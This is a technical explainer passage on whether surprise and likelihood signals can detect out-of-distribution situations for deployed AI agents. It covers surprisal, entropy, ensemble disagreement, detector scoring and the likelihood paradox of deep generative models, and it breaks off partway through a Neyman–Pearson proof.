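# Can surprise signals reliably detect out-of-distribution situations in deployed AI agents?

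## What is a surprise signal, and what would it have to detect?

A surprise signal is a number, computed while a system runs, that should rise when the system encounters something its training did not cover. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same distribution of situations as the training data, and the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise such inputs is called OOD detection. A learned system produces an output for any input, and that output may look as confident on an unfamiliar input as on a familiar one. Designers of AI agents (systems that act over many steps, such as robots or software assistants that operate a computer) therefore use surprise signals to decide when the agent should stop or call a person.

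On 15 June 2026, Dot, a delivery robot that DoorDash operates in Arizona, rolled into a police operation in Chandler, where officers were investigating a possible weapons incident. Prada's *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026) reports that the officers repeatedly ordered the robot to turn around, and that it stayed even when they set off a flashbang. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) places the explosion at the window of a nearby home. The police eventually had to contact the company, and a technician took the robot away in a truck. In a statement quoted by the legal writer Moritz, DoorDash said the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting. A measure of rarity is the obvious candidate for a signal that could have triggered a call to DoorDash before the police made one, because shouting officers and an explosion are rare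 on a delivery route.

### The basic signals

The simplest such measure is surprisal. If a model gives an observation $x$ the probability $p(x)$, its surprisal is

$$s(x) = -\log p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. An event of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one of probability 1/1,024 has 10. For a continuous quantity such as a sensor reading, $p$ is a density, and densities can exceed 1, so surprisal can be negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, so the least surprising reading has a surprisal of about −2 bits. Switching from metres to centimetres would change that figure, so it is more useful to compare a reading's surprisal with those of ordinary data in the same units.

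Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for them the usual summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N)/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $i$ in bits: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, knowing the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind choice among four equally likely tokens. The base of the power has to match the base of the logarithm. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, a study of when a robot should ask for help, print the formula with $e$ outside and base 2 inside, which would turn the same three tokens into 7.4. The averaging matters more in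 practice. If 99 tokens carry 1 bit each and a single token carries 10, perplexity moves only from 2 to about 2.13, although that one token might be the name of the wrong file to delete.

Image models have a similar convention, bits per dimension, which divides the surprisal in bits by the number $D$ of values in the input:

$$\mathrm{BPD} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a total of 10,752 bits comes to 3.5 bits per dimension. Even a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 307 bits over the whole image, or a factor of about $2^{307}$ in probability.

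All of these need an observation to score. Predictive entropy needs only the model's forecast $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over the possible outcomes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is the surprisal that a model should expect on average. An even split between two outcomes gives 1 bit, and a forecast of 99% against 1% gives about 0.08 bits. If the 1% outcome occurs, its surprisal is 6.6 bits. A confident model that turns out to be wrong therefore has low entropy before the outcome and high surprisal only after it, which can be too late for an agent deciding whether to act.

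Ensemble disagreement can also come before the outcome, but it requires several models. Engineers train $M$ predictors separately, give them all the same input and measure the spread of their outputs around the mean:

$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)} - \bar{s}\right\rVert^2.$$

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward, applies this formula to predictions of the agent's next state. Suppose three models predict that a robot on dry pavement will advance 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The disagreement is about 0.007 square metres. On ice, which was not in their training data, the models might predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 metres, and the disagreement would rise to about 0.43 square metres.

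For models that output probabilities there is a version in terms of entropy, which Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, use on images of ships and buoys. It takes the entropy of the average forecast and subtracts the average entropy of the individual forecasts:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right).$$

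If two models both forecast 50–50, their average forecast has 1 bit of entropy and so does each individual forecast, so the difference is zero. This shared forecast indicates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data itself. If each model is instead certain of a different outcome, the average forecast is still 50–50 with 1 bit of entropy, but the individual forecasts have none, so the difference is 1 bit. This disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data. Predictive entropy, the entropy of the average forecast, is 1 bit in both cases, so it cannot separate them on its own.

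Any of these numbers becomes an alarm once someone sets a threshold. Density thresholds date back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which treats novel input as an important potential source of error in a network in routine use. Bishop estimated the density of the training inputs, took low density as a sign of novelty, and tested the procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. This method assumes that normal inputs receive higher likelihoods than abnormal ones. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues describe that assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but note that modern generative models can reverse the order. Even with a perfect density estimate, a density threshold is the best possible test only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space, and there is rarely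 reason to think they are.

### Unfamiliar, failing, or in need of a check

A surprise signal could be meant to detect any of three things, which much of the literature conflates. The first is unfamiliarity, where the input comes from a different distribution. The second is failure, where the agent is about to do its task badly. The third is the need for oversight, where an outside check would improve the expected outcome enough to be worth doing.

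A situation can be unfamiliar without causing general failure. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across major corridors. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software also sometimes requests confirmation from a human, and the blackout caused a spike in those requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Confirmations that cause almost no delay on a normal day became a problem because so many cars requested them at once. Waymo's account does not give the number of confirmations that changed what a car did, which would help in judging whether the checks were worth the delays.

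Unfamiliarity, error and harm do not always occur together. Fortune (2025) relays a story from the co-founder of Serve Robotics about a delivery robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat, which was unfamiliar but apparently harmless. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery drone whose vision system misses a distant bird of an unknown breed, an error much less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. An office agent that types the wrong account number into a routine payment form makes an error without meeting anything unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when test and training distributions are identical.

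Part of the confusion comes from how terms are defined. Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition of OOD data and that engineers often apply the label to whatever made a model fail, which makes "OOD inputs cause failures" true by definition. The word "help" can be just as ambiguous. Karli and colleagues had annotators mark a robot's step as needing help if the action did not contribute to progress on the task, a judgement they admit is subjective. This labels failure without considering the demand on a human's attention or the chance that the human could do better. Some designs deliberately separate these targets. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot monitor with one module for unfamiliar states and another for impending failure, on the view that they catch different kinds of error.

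Inputs can be unfamiliar in two main ways. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the right answer. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This happens when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and then fly it at night, since a tree should still be labeled a tree. Under semantic shift, the system meets kinds of things that were absent from its training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a cat and dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane and has no correct answer available. The distinction affects what an alarm should detect. A good system should often keep working through covariate shift, so the drone should not alert its operator every evening at dusk unless its vision actually fails in the dark. Under semantic shift, more confidence in one of the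 old answers doesn't help.

The airplane also shows why predictive entropy doesn't directly measure unfamiliarity. Entropy here reflects uncertainty about which known label fits. A blurred photograph that might be a cat or a dog has high entropy even though it is in-distribution, while an airplane that happens to share some feature separating cats from dogs may have very low entropy. Li and colleagues regard this as a mismatch of objectives that no change to the scoring rule can fix.

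### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three normal inputs have surprise scores of 1, 2 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones score 2.5 and 4. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

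AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it requires no threshold and does not depend on how rare unfamiliar cases are. But anyone running a detector has to pick a threshold, and the share of alarms that are correct depends on that rarity. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's steps is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those steps but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 steps, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms are correct.

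Many papers therefore also report an error rate at a fixed threshold, usually "FPR at 95%", the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. The figure has two incompatible meanings, depending on which class the researchers call positive. In *In or Out?* (2023), a study of image benchmarks, normal inputs are the positives: the threshold lets 95% of them pass, and the error is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass too. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. Mittag and colleagues take anomalies as the positives, so that their threshold catches 95% of anomalies and the error is the share of normal moments flagged along with them. One detector can easily score 40% by the convention of *In or Out?* and 30% by that of Mittag and colleagues. Becktor and colleagues complain that papers on outlier detection cite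 one another while switching between the two without explicit clarification. A reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which one is in use. (AUROC escapes the problem, since swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.)

For an agent, the speed of detection also matters. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm after it. If a fault begins at step 166 and the score first crosses the threshold at step 186, the delay is 20 steps. If a fault never triggers an alarm, Mittag and colleagues record the alarm as coming at the last step, so a long average delay may mean slow detection or some missed faults. Some scores also drift upwards towards the end of every run, faulty or not, so a detector that uses one will seem to find any fault that starts partway through. To correct for this, Mittag and colleagues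 compare each score after the fault with scores from a clean run at the same time steps.

### Why an agent is harder to monitor than a classifier

An agent's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone company that collects training data with slow, cautious flights and then deploys an aggressive flying policy. Other aircraft respond differently to an aggressive drone, so the drone itself causes the shift that makes its predictions of their behaviour wrong. An agent's inputs are also correlated in time. Training shuffles together images from many trips in all weathers, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather, so even an ordinary rainy trip is a skewed sample of the training data. A monitor that treats each frame as an independent draw will misjudge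 how much evidence a hundred rainy frames provide.

The fault may not be visible in any single observation, either. Mittag and colleagues inject several faults of this sort into LunarLander, a simple simulated game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. In one, the simulator replaces each recorded observation with an earlier one, up to ten steps old. Every individual reading is a perfectly normal position and speed, so a detector that scores readings one by one has nothing to find. In another, the craft's movements become exaggerated only on steps when the agent commands the main engine. The positions it passes through may all be plausible; what has changed is the link between action and consequence. Detecting that takes a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation from the agent's history and its action, and a score such as

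$$-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The same event can be ordinary under $p(s_{t+1})$ and astonishing under $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A craft drifting to the left is unremarkable unless the agent has just fired the engine that should push it right.

An agent also cannot decline to answer, as a classifier can. Whatever the monitor reports, the robot has to do something next, and the fallback has its own risks. Sinha and colleagues worry about a drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road. Stopping and waiting is a sensible fallback for a delivery robot on most pavements, but in Chandler it kept Dot inside a police cordon that officers wanted it to leave.

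## Why do generative models find unfamiliar data unsurprising?

Applying Bishop's density threshold to photographs requires a model of their probability density. The natural choice is a deep generative model, a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can generate new ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that several such models often assigned higher density to images unlike anything in their training data than to familiar ones.

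### The house-number result

Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ until the lists for training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian (independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1). The density of an image then follows exactly:

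$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is higher when $z$ lies closer to the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, is higher where $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

The researchers trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. With each model, they scored held-out images from the collection it was trained on. They then scored house numbers (SVHN) with the first model and handwritten digits (MNIST) with the second. They also scored two artificial extremes. Scores are in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a less surprising image.

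| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 | – |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | – | 1.833 |
| A single uniform shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between house numbers and held-out photographs is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of house-number scores was shifted towards high density, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.055 against house numbers when low likelihood was the alarm, far below the 0.5 expected from chance. Using high likelihood as the alarm would work for this pair but fail for others. When the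 datasets are swapped, for example, a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood, and the original alarm has an AUROC of 0.991.

Random pixels were by far the most surprising images in the table, so likelihood does detect some unfamiliar images. It fails on images that are both unfamiliar and simple. A robot monitor built on the first of these models would rate the uniform grey frame of a broken camera as much less surprising than a typical photograph from its training set.

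Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Two Glow models, one trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and the other on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the CIFAR-10 result almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either.

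### Lower variance, lower entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of pixel values. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but those of SVHN vary less, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A one-dimensional model is enough to see why this matters. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data have mean 0 and variance $v$. The average log-density, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), is

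$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{v}{2}.$$

Data that match the model have variance $v = 1$ and an average log-likelihood of −1.419 nats per dimension. Data with $v = 0.25$ average −1.044, which is 0.375 nats higher, even though the model was never fitted to them. Over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the difference would be 1,152 nats. The same calculation explains the asymmetry, because under a model with variance 0.25, data with variance 1 score 1.5 nats per dimension below data that match the model.

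An experiment supports this account. When researchers reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose.

The variance calculation predicts the right direction but much too small an effect. In the three colour channels, the variance of house numbers is only 11% to 21% below that of CIFAR-10. If pixels were independent Gaussians, this difference would raise the log-likelihood of house numbers by about 0.13 bits per dimension. Under any Gaussian fitted to the training data, even a uniform image at the mean could gain no more than half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per dimension. The observed gaps are 1.075 bits for house numbers and almost 2.9 for uniform grey. In the ordinary Glow, the reversal came from the volume term, on which house numbers scored well above CIFAR-10 images. They scored slightly below them on the Gaussian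 term. Yet when Nalisnick and colleagues built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, house numbers still received the higher likelihood.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) criticizes the variance analysis for treating the learned distribution as a single Gaussian, although a dataset like FashionMNIST has separate clusters for trousers, shoes and bags. A flow has to bend one Gaussian into several clusters, which can leave high density in the gaps between them. Replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits. But a flow with a single Gaussian trained only on trousers also had the problem, so the clusters cannot be the whole cause.

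There is a more general version of the variance argument that does not need Gaussians. For data from a distribution $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write the average log-likelihood as

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between data and model and is zero when they agree. The second is the entropy of the incoming data, which doesn't depend on the model. In the one-dimensional example, the mismatch lowers the narrow data's average log-likelihood by 0.318 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by 0.693 nats, for a net gain of 0.375. Simple images also have low entropy, which helps them pass a likelihood threshold.

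### Dense regions that no sample reaches

Variance and entropy don't explain why a model that gives house numbers such high density never seems to generate them. This happens because a region's probability is its density times its volume, and in high dimensions the densest region can have almost no volume.

In $d$ dimensions the log-density of a standard Gaussian is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

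The squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is zero at the origin and averages $d$ over random samples, so the log-density is about $d/2$ nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample. For $d = 3{,}072$ the difference is 1,536 nats, which makes the density at the origin about $10^{667}$ times higher. But samples lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55.4, and the probability that a sample falls within half that radius is below $10^{-424}$. The thin shell around the sphere is roughly the typical set.

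*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) bases its explanation on this mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. On this view, images of house numbers may lie in a dense region outside the typical set of CIFAR-10, so a detector should flag densities that are too high as well as too low.

In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, which doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that house numbers lie near the origin of the Gaussian. The general point about density and volume still holds in pixel space. It explains how images can have high density and still not appear among the model's samples, but not why house numbers in particular get high density.

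Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also question whether the typical set is the right definition of normal. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence of exactly 75 heads in that set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, because 100 heads is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaced. If normal inputs are those in a small set with nearly all the probability, both sets qualify, but only the second includes 100 heads. This is a good objection to typicality as a definition of normal, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why sampling practically never produces the densest point.

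### What flows learn about pixels

The volume term makes more sense once one looks at how a flow raises the likelihood of its training images. In the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, each layer divides the pixels into two parts, for example like the black and white squares of a checkerboard. It leaves one part, $x_{\mathrm{id}}$, as it is and transforms the other:

$$y = \bigl(x_{\mathrm{change}} + t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\bigr)\cdot e^{s(x_{\mathrm{id}})}.$$

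A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged pixels. The volume term is the sum of the values of $s$, so training pushes them up. But a large $s$ also magnifies $y$, which moves it away from the centre of the Gaussian unless $-t$ is very close to $x_{\mathrm{change}}$. A layer can therefore produce a high likelihood only if it accurately predicts the changed half of the pixels from the unchanged half.

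The easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy the colours around it. This works on photographs of dogs, and it works even better on images of house numbers, which contain large patches of nearly uniform colour. Consistent with this, the scales were especially large on plain backgrounds. The variance calculation did not capture this effect because it assumed a fixed Gaussian, which has the same width for every image, whereas a flow can narrow its predictions wherever an image is smooth.

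Kirichenko and colleagues then split images into top and bottom halves, so that most of the hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. A flow trained only on clothing could still reconstruct half of a handwritten digit, because an earlier layer had encoded information about that half in the other, and the next layer decoded it. Limiting the capacity of the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ made this encoding and decoding harder, and the flow then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the same change narrowed the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

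Models other than flows also rely on local detail. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) restricted a PixelCNN to predicting each pixel from at most 24 nearby ones. Its samples had consistent textures but depicted nothing recognisable. On CIFAR-10 this model did somewhat worse than a full PixelCNN, with 3.25 bits per dimension against 3.12. On house numbers both scored 2.13, so whatever the full model had learned about the larger structure of photographs did not change the average likelihood of house numbers.

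Replacing pixels with a better description of the image partly fixes the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a flow to 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73. It was close to 1 for the other five pairings of training and test data among CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Since 1,792 dimensions is still a lot, high dimension alone cannot explain the original failure. But 0.73 is weak for two datasets that look so different, and the method required a classifier that had already learned to recognise objects.

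Normalizing flows trained on one class of particle-physics event gave the other class lower likelihood on average. This held on two tabular datasets, with 15 and 50 features, and AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. Image models, by contrast, can give unfamiliar data higher likelihood, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines this difference. The tabular results are encouraging for agents that observe a few positions and speeds, but less so for agents that rely on a camera.

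### Is the model wrong about house numbers?

Under the explanations based on variance, entropy and typicality, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give house numbers high density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this implausible because the process that produced CIFAR-10 would presumably never produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any positive density is an estimation error. They admit that nobody can test this assumption. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that, under this assumption, a perfect model would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, and that since no experiment shows this, poor fit may be part of the problem.

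Even a small modeling error can make unfamiliar images less surprising than normal ones. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible unfamiliar images with true probability zero. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of one in a million, while each normal image has 0.99 in a million, so a likelihood test ranks every unfamiliar image as more normal than any normal image. The average surprisal of normal images rises by only 0.01 nats, from about 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 unfamiliar images instead of 10,000, misplacing just 0.01% of the probability would produce the same ranking and raise average surprisal by 0.0001 nats. Both models would be almost perfect by the usual measure of quality, likelihood on held-out data.

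Training does little to prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density matches it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of outside images. Both have the same training likelihood, so the design of the network and the training procedure determine which kind of density the model learns. A flow was able to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers when it was trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But it gave celebrity faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so this remedy works only for kinds of unfamiliar data that an engineer has anticipated.

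Simple images are the likeliest place for such errors because they take up so little room. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe this with local intrinsic dimension: roughly, the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image and remain in the region that the model treats as dense. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one is wide in two directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and very thin in the third, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The other has a tiny weight $\delta$, is wide in only one direction and is thin in two. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

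$$\frac{p(\text{centre of the small one})}{p(\text{centre of the main one})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the small component is ten times as dense at its centre, but it produces only one sample in a million. For images, the small component would correspond to digits under a model of clothing. As this predicts, Kamkari and colleagues found that digits had higher likelihood than clothing and lower estimated intrinsic dimension. The asymmetry also follows, because a model that gave high density to a more complex collection would have to spread that density over a large volume, and would then generate such images. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, fail too. One trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 against house numbers, almost the same as the flow's 0.063.

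Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because images generated by the models themselves also scored below the unfamiliar ones. This objection is weaker than it looks, because in the example with a million normal images, nearly all samples from the faulty model would be normal and would also score below the unfamiliar ones. They also accept that the model differs from the true distribution on a set of small volume. The two explanations are better read together, with the model being wrong and low dimension allowing the error to have little effect on its overall fit.

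### Why a perfect density would still be no guarantee

Suppose that the estimation problem were solved. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density threshold could still fail, because density depends on the coordinates in which someone records the data. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density at $f(x)$ is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

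In one dimension, this divides the old density by the slope of $f$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose a dart lands uniformly at random on a round board of radius 1, and let $r$ be its distance from the centre. The density of $r$ is $2r$, which is 1.8 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $r = 0.1$, so darts near the centre look unusual. Recording $r^2$ instead divides this density by the slope of $r^2$, which is also $2r$. The density is then 1 everywhere, and no dart looks more unusual than another. A typicality test cannot distinguish the darts either, because every point has exactly the average density. Recording $r^4$ divides the original density by $4r^3$, which gives $1/(2r^2)$. The dart at $r = 0.9$ now has density 0.62 and the dart at $r = 0.1$ has density 50, so the original ranking is reversed. The darts' positions are the same in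 all three cases, and each of $r$, $r^2$ and $r^4$ can be computed from the others.

In one dimension, a change of coordinates $f$ with slope $p(x)/s(x)$ turns the density $p(x)$ into exactly $s(x)$, where $s(x)$ can be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Le Lan and Dinh prove the same for many dimensions. They also show that this freedom remains when the overall distribution is fixed, as it is in a flow with a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, a suitable change of coordinates swaps the densities of any two points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

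The same problem can arise with ordinary pixel values as well as contrived coordinates, because pixel values are the product of lenses, sensors and processing that nobody designed for anomaly detection. Le Lan and Dinh construct a picture in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is pure white. A viewer would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the blacks spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times the size of the whites' region, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold instead flags a rare dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

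The argument proves that bad coordinates exist, but not that a given set of features is bad for a given set of anomalies. That has to be tested by experiment, as with the EfficientNet features. Changing coordinates also doesn't change the probability of a region. A dart lands within 0.1 of the centre 1% of the time in any coordinates, though someone has to decide which regions to consider. The ratio of two densities also stays the same, because both change by the same factor. Several corrected scores use such ratios, but they require a second distribution to represent what anomalies look like. The formula applies only to continuous data. Text consists of discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of how to split text into tokens is arbitrary in a similar way.

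The most disputed exception concerns inputs that are impossible under the training distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that zero density stays zero in any coordinates, so a perfect model would catch house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether real anomalies are impossible or only very rare. Most anomalies a deployed agent meets are surely very rare rather than impossible. The explosion in Chandler, for example, was unusual for a delivery robot but still possible.

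Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that, without some assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs look like, any test of single inputs does no better than chance against some of them. For example, suppose that normal data come from an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian, and each point is moved along its circle around the centre until it lies on a diagonal line. The resulting distribution is different, but every point keeps its density under the original Gaussian, so a density test cannot detect the change.

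### The explanations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that the house-number result is part of a broader pattern. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that density estimates from trained deep networks, including autoregressive models like PixelCNN, flows and diffusion models, consistently rank simple images highest. The same ranking appeared when the researchers retrained on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and even when they trained on just one of those images. The single-image result is hard to explain by the spread of the training data alone, because one image has no spread across examples for simpler images to fall within. It fits better with the view that the networks learn generic local structure whatever the training set. Densities estimated on learned representations showed the same preference, so replacing pixels with features may reduce the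 problem without removing it. According to the paper, it is still unknown why so many different designs produce this ranking.

Researchers still use entropy to explain the failure. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proves lower bounds on how much average likelihoods shift in favour of familiar inputs when the entropy of unfamiliar inputs is raised relative to theirs. Typicality also remains in use, in a refined form. *Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the failure to unfamiliar data that lie closer to the peak of the distribution along low-variance directions, which dominate the likelihood. The dispute over whether the cause is estimation error or a true high density is largely unresolved. It may remain so, because it depends on whether the training distribution could ever produce a house number, which cannot be tested. None of this work has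 restored confidence in raw likelihood as a detector. Li and colleagues, who reject predictive entropy as a measure of unfamiliarity, do not regard generative models as a principled remedy either.

The models can retain traces of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data even when the likelihood fails to reflect it. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the lists $z$ that a flow trained on clothing computed for handwritten digits, and could make out the edges of the digits in what should have been pure noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, find that flows turn unfamiliar images into noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture. The Gaussian term depends only on the length of $z$, so it cannot register the outline of a digit in a list whose length is ordinary.

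## Can likelihood be corrected so that it detects unfamiliar data?

Most corrections add a point of comparison, which a raw likelihood lacks. Suppose a model of animal photographs assigns an image a surprisal of 7,000 bits. This suggests the image is familiar if every other plausible model would assign it 9,000 bits, but unfamiliar if a model of house numbers would assign it only 5,000.

### The missing denominator

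Suppose each input comes either from the familiar distribution $p$ or from an unfamiliar distribution $q$, and the designer of a detector knows both. The designer chooses a set $R$ of inputs that will raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is $P(R)$, the probability of $R$ under $p$, and the detection rate is $Q(R)$, its probability under $q$. The designer wants to maximize $Q(R)$ while keeping $P(R)$ at or below a limit $\alpha$.

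Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. Adding a small region around $x$ to the alarm set spends $p(x)$ of the budget per unit of volume and gains $q(x)$ of detection. The cheapest detections are therefore those with the lowest ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, and the best alarm set is

$$R^* = \left\{x : \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} < c\right\},$$

with $c$ chosen so that $P(R^*) = \alpha$. To prove it, take any other set $R$ within the budget. The quantity $p - cq$ is negative everywhere inside $R^*$ and nowhere outside it, so no set has a lower total of $p - cq$ than $R^*$. Hence

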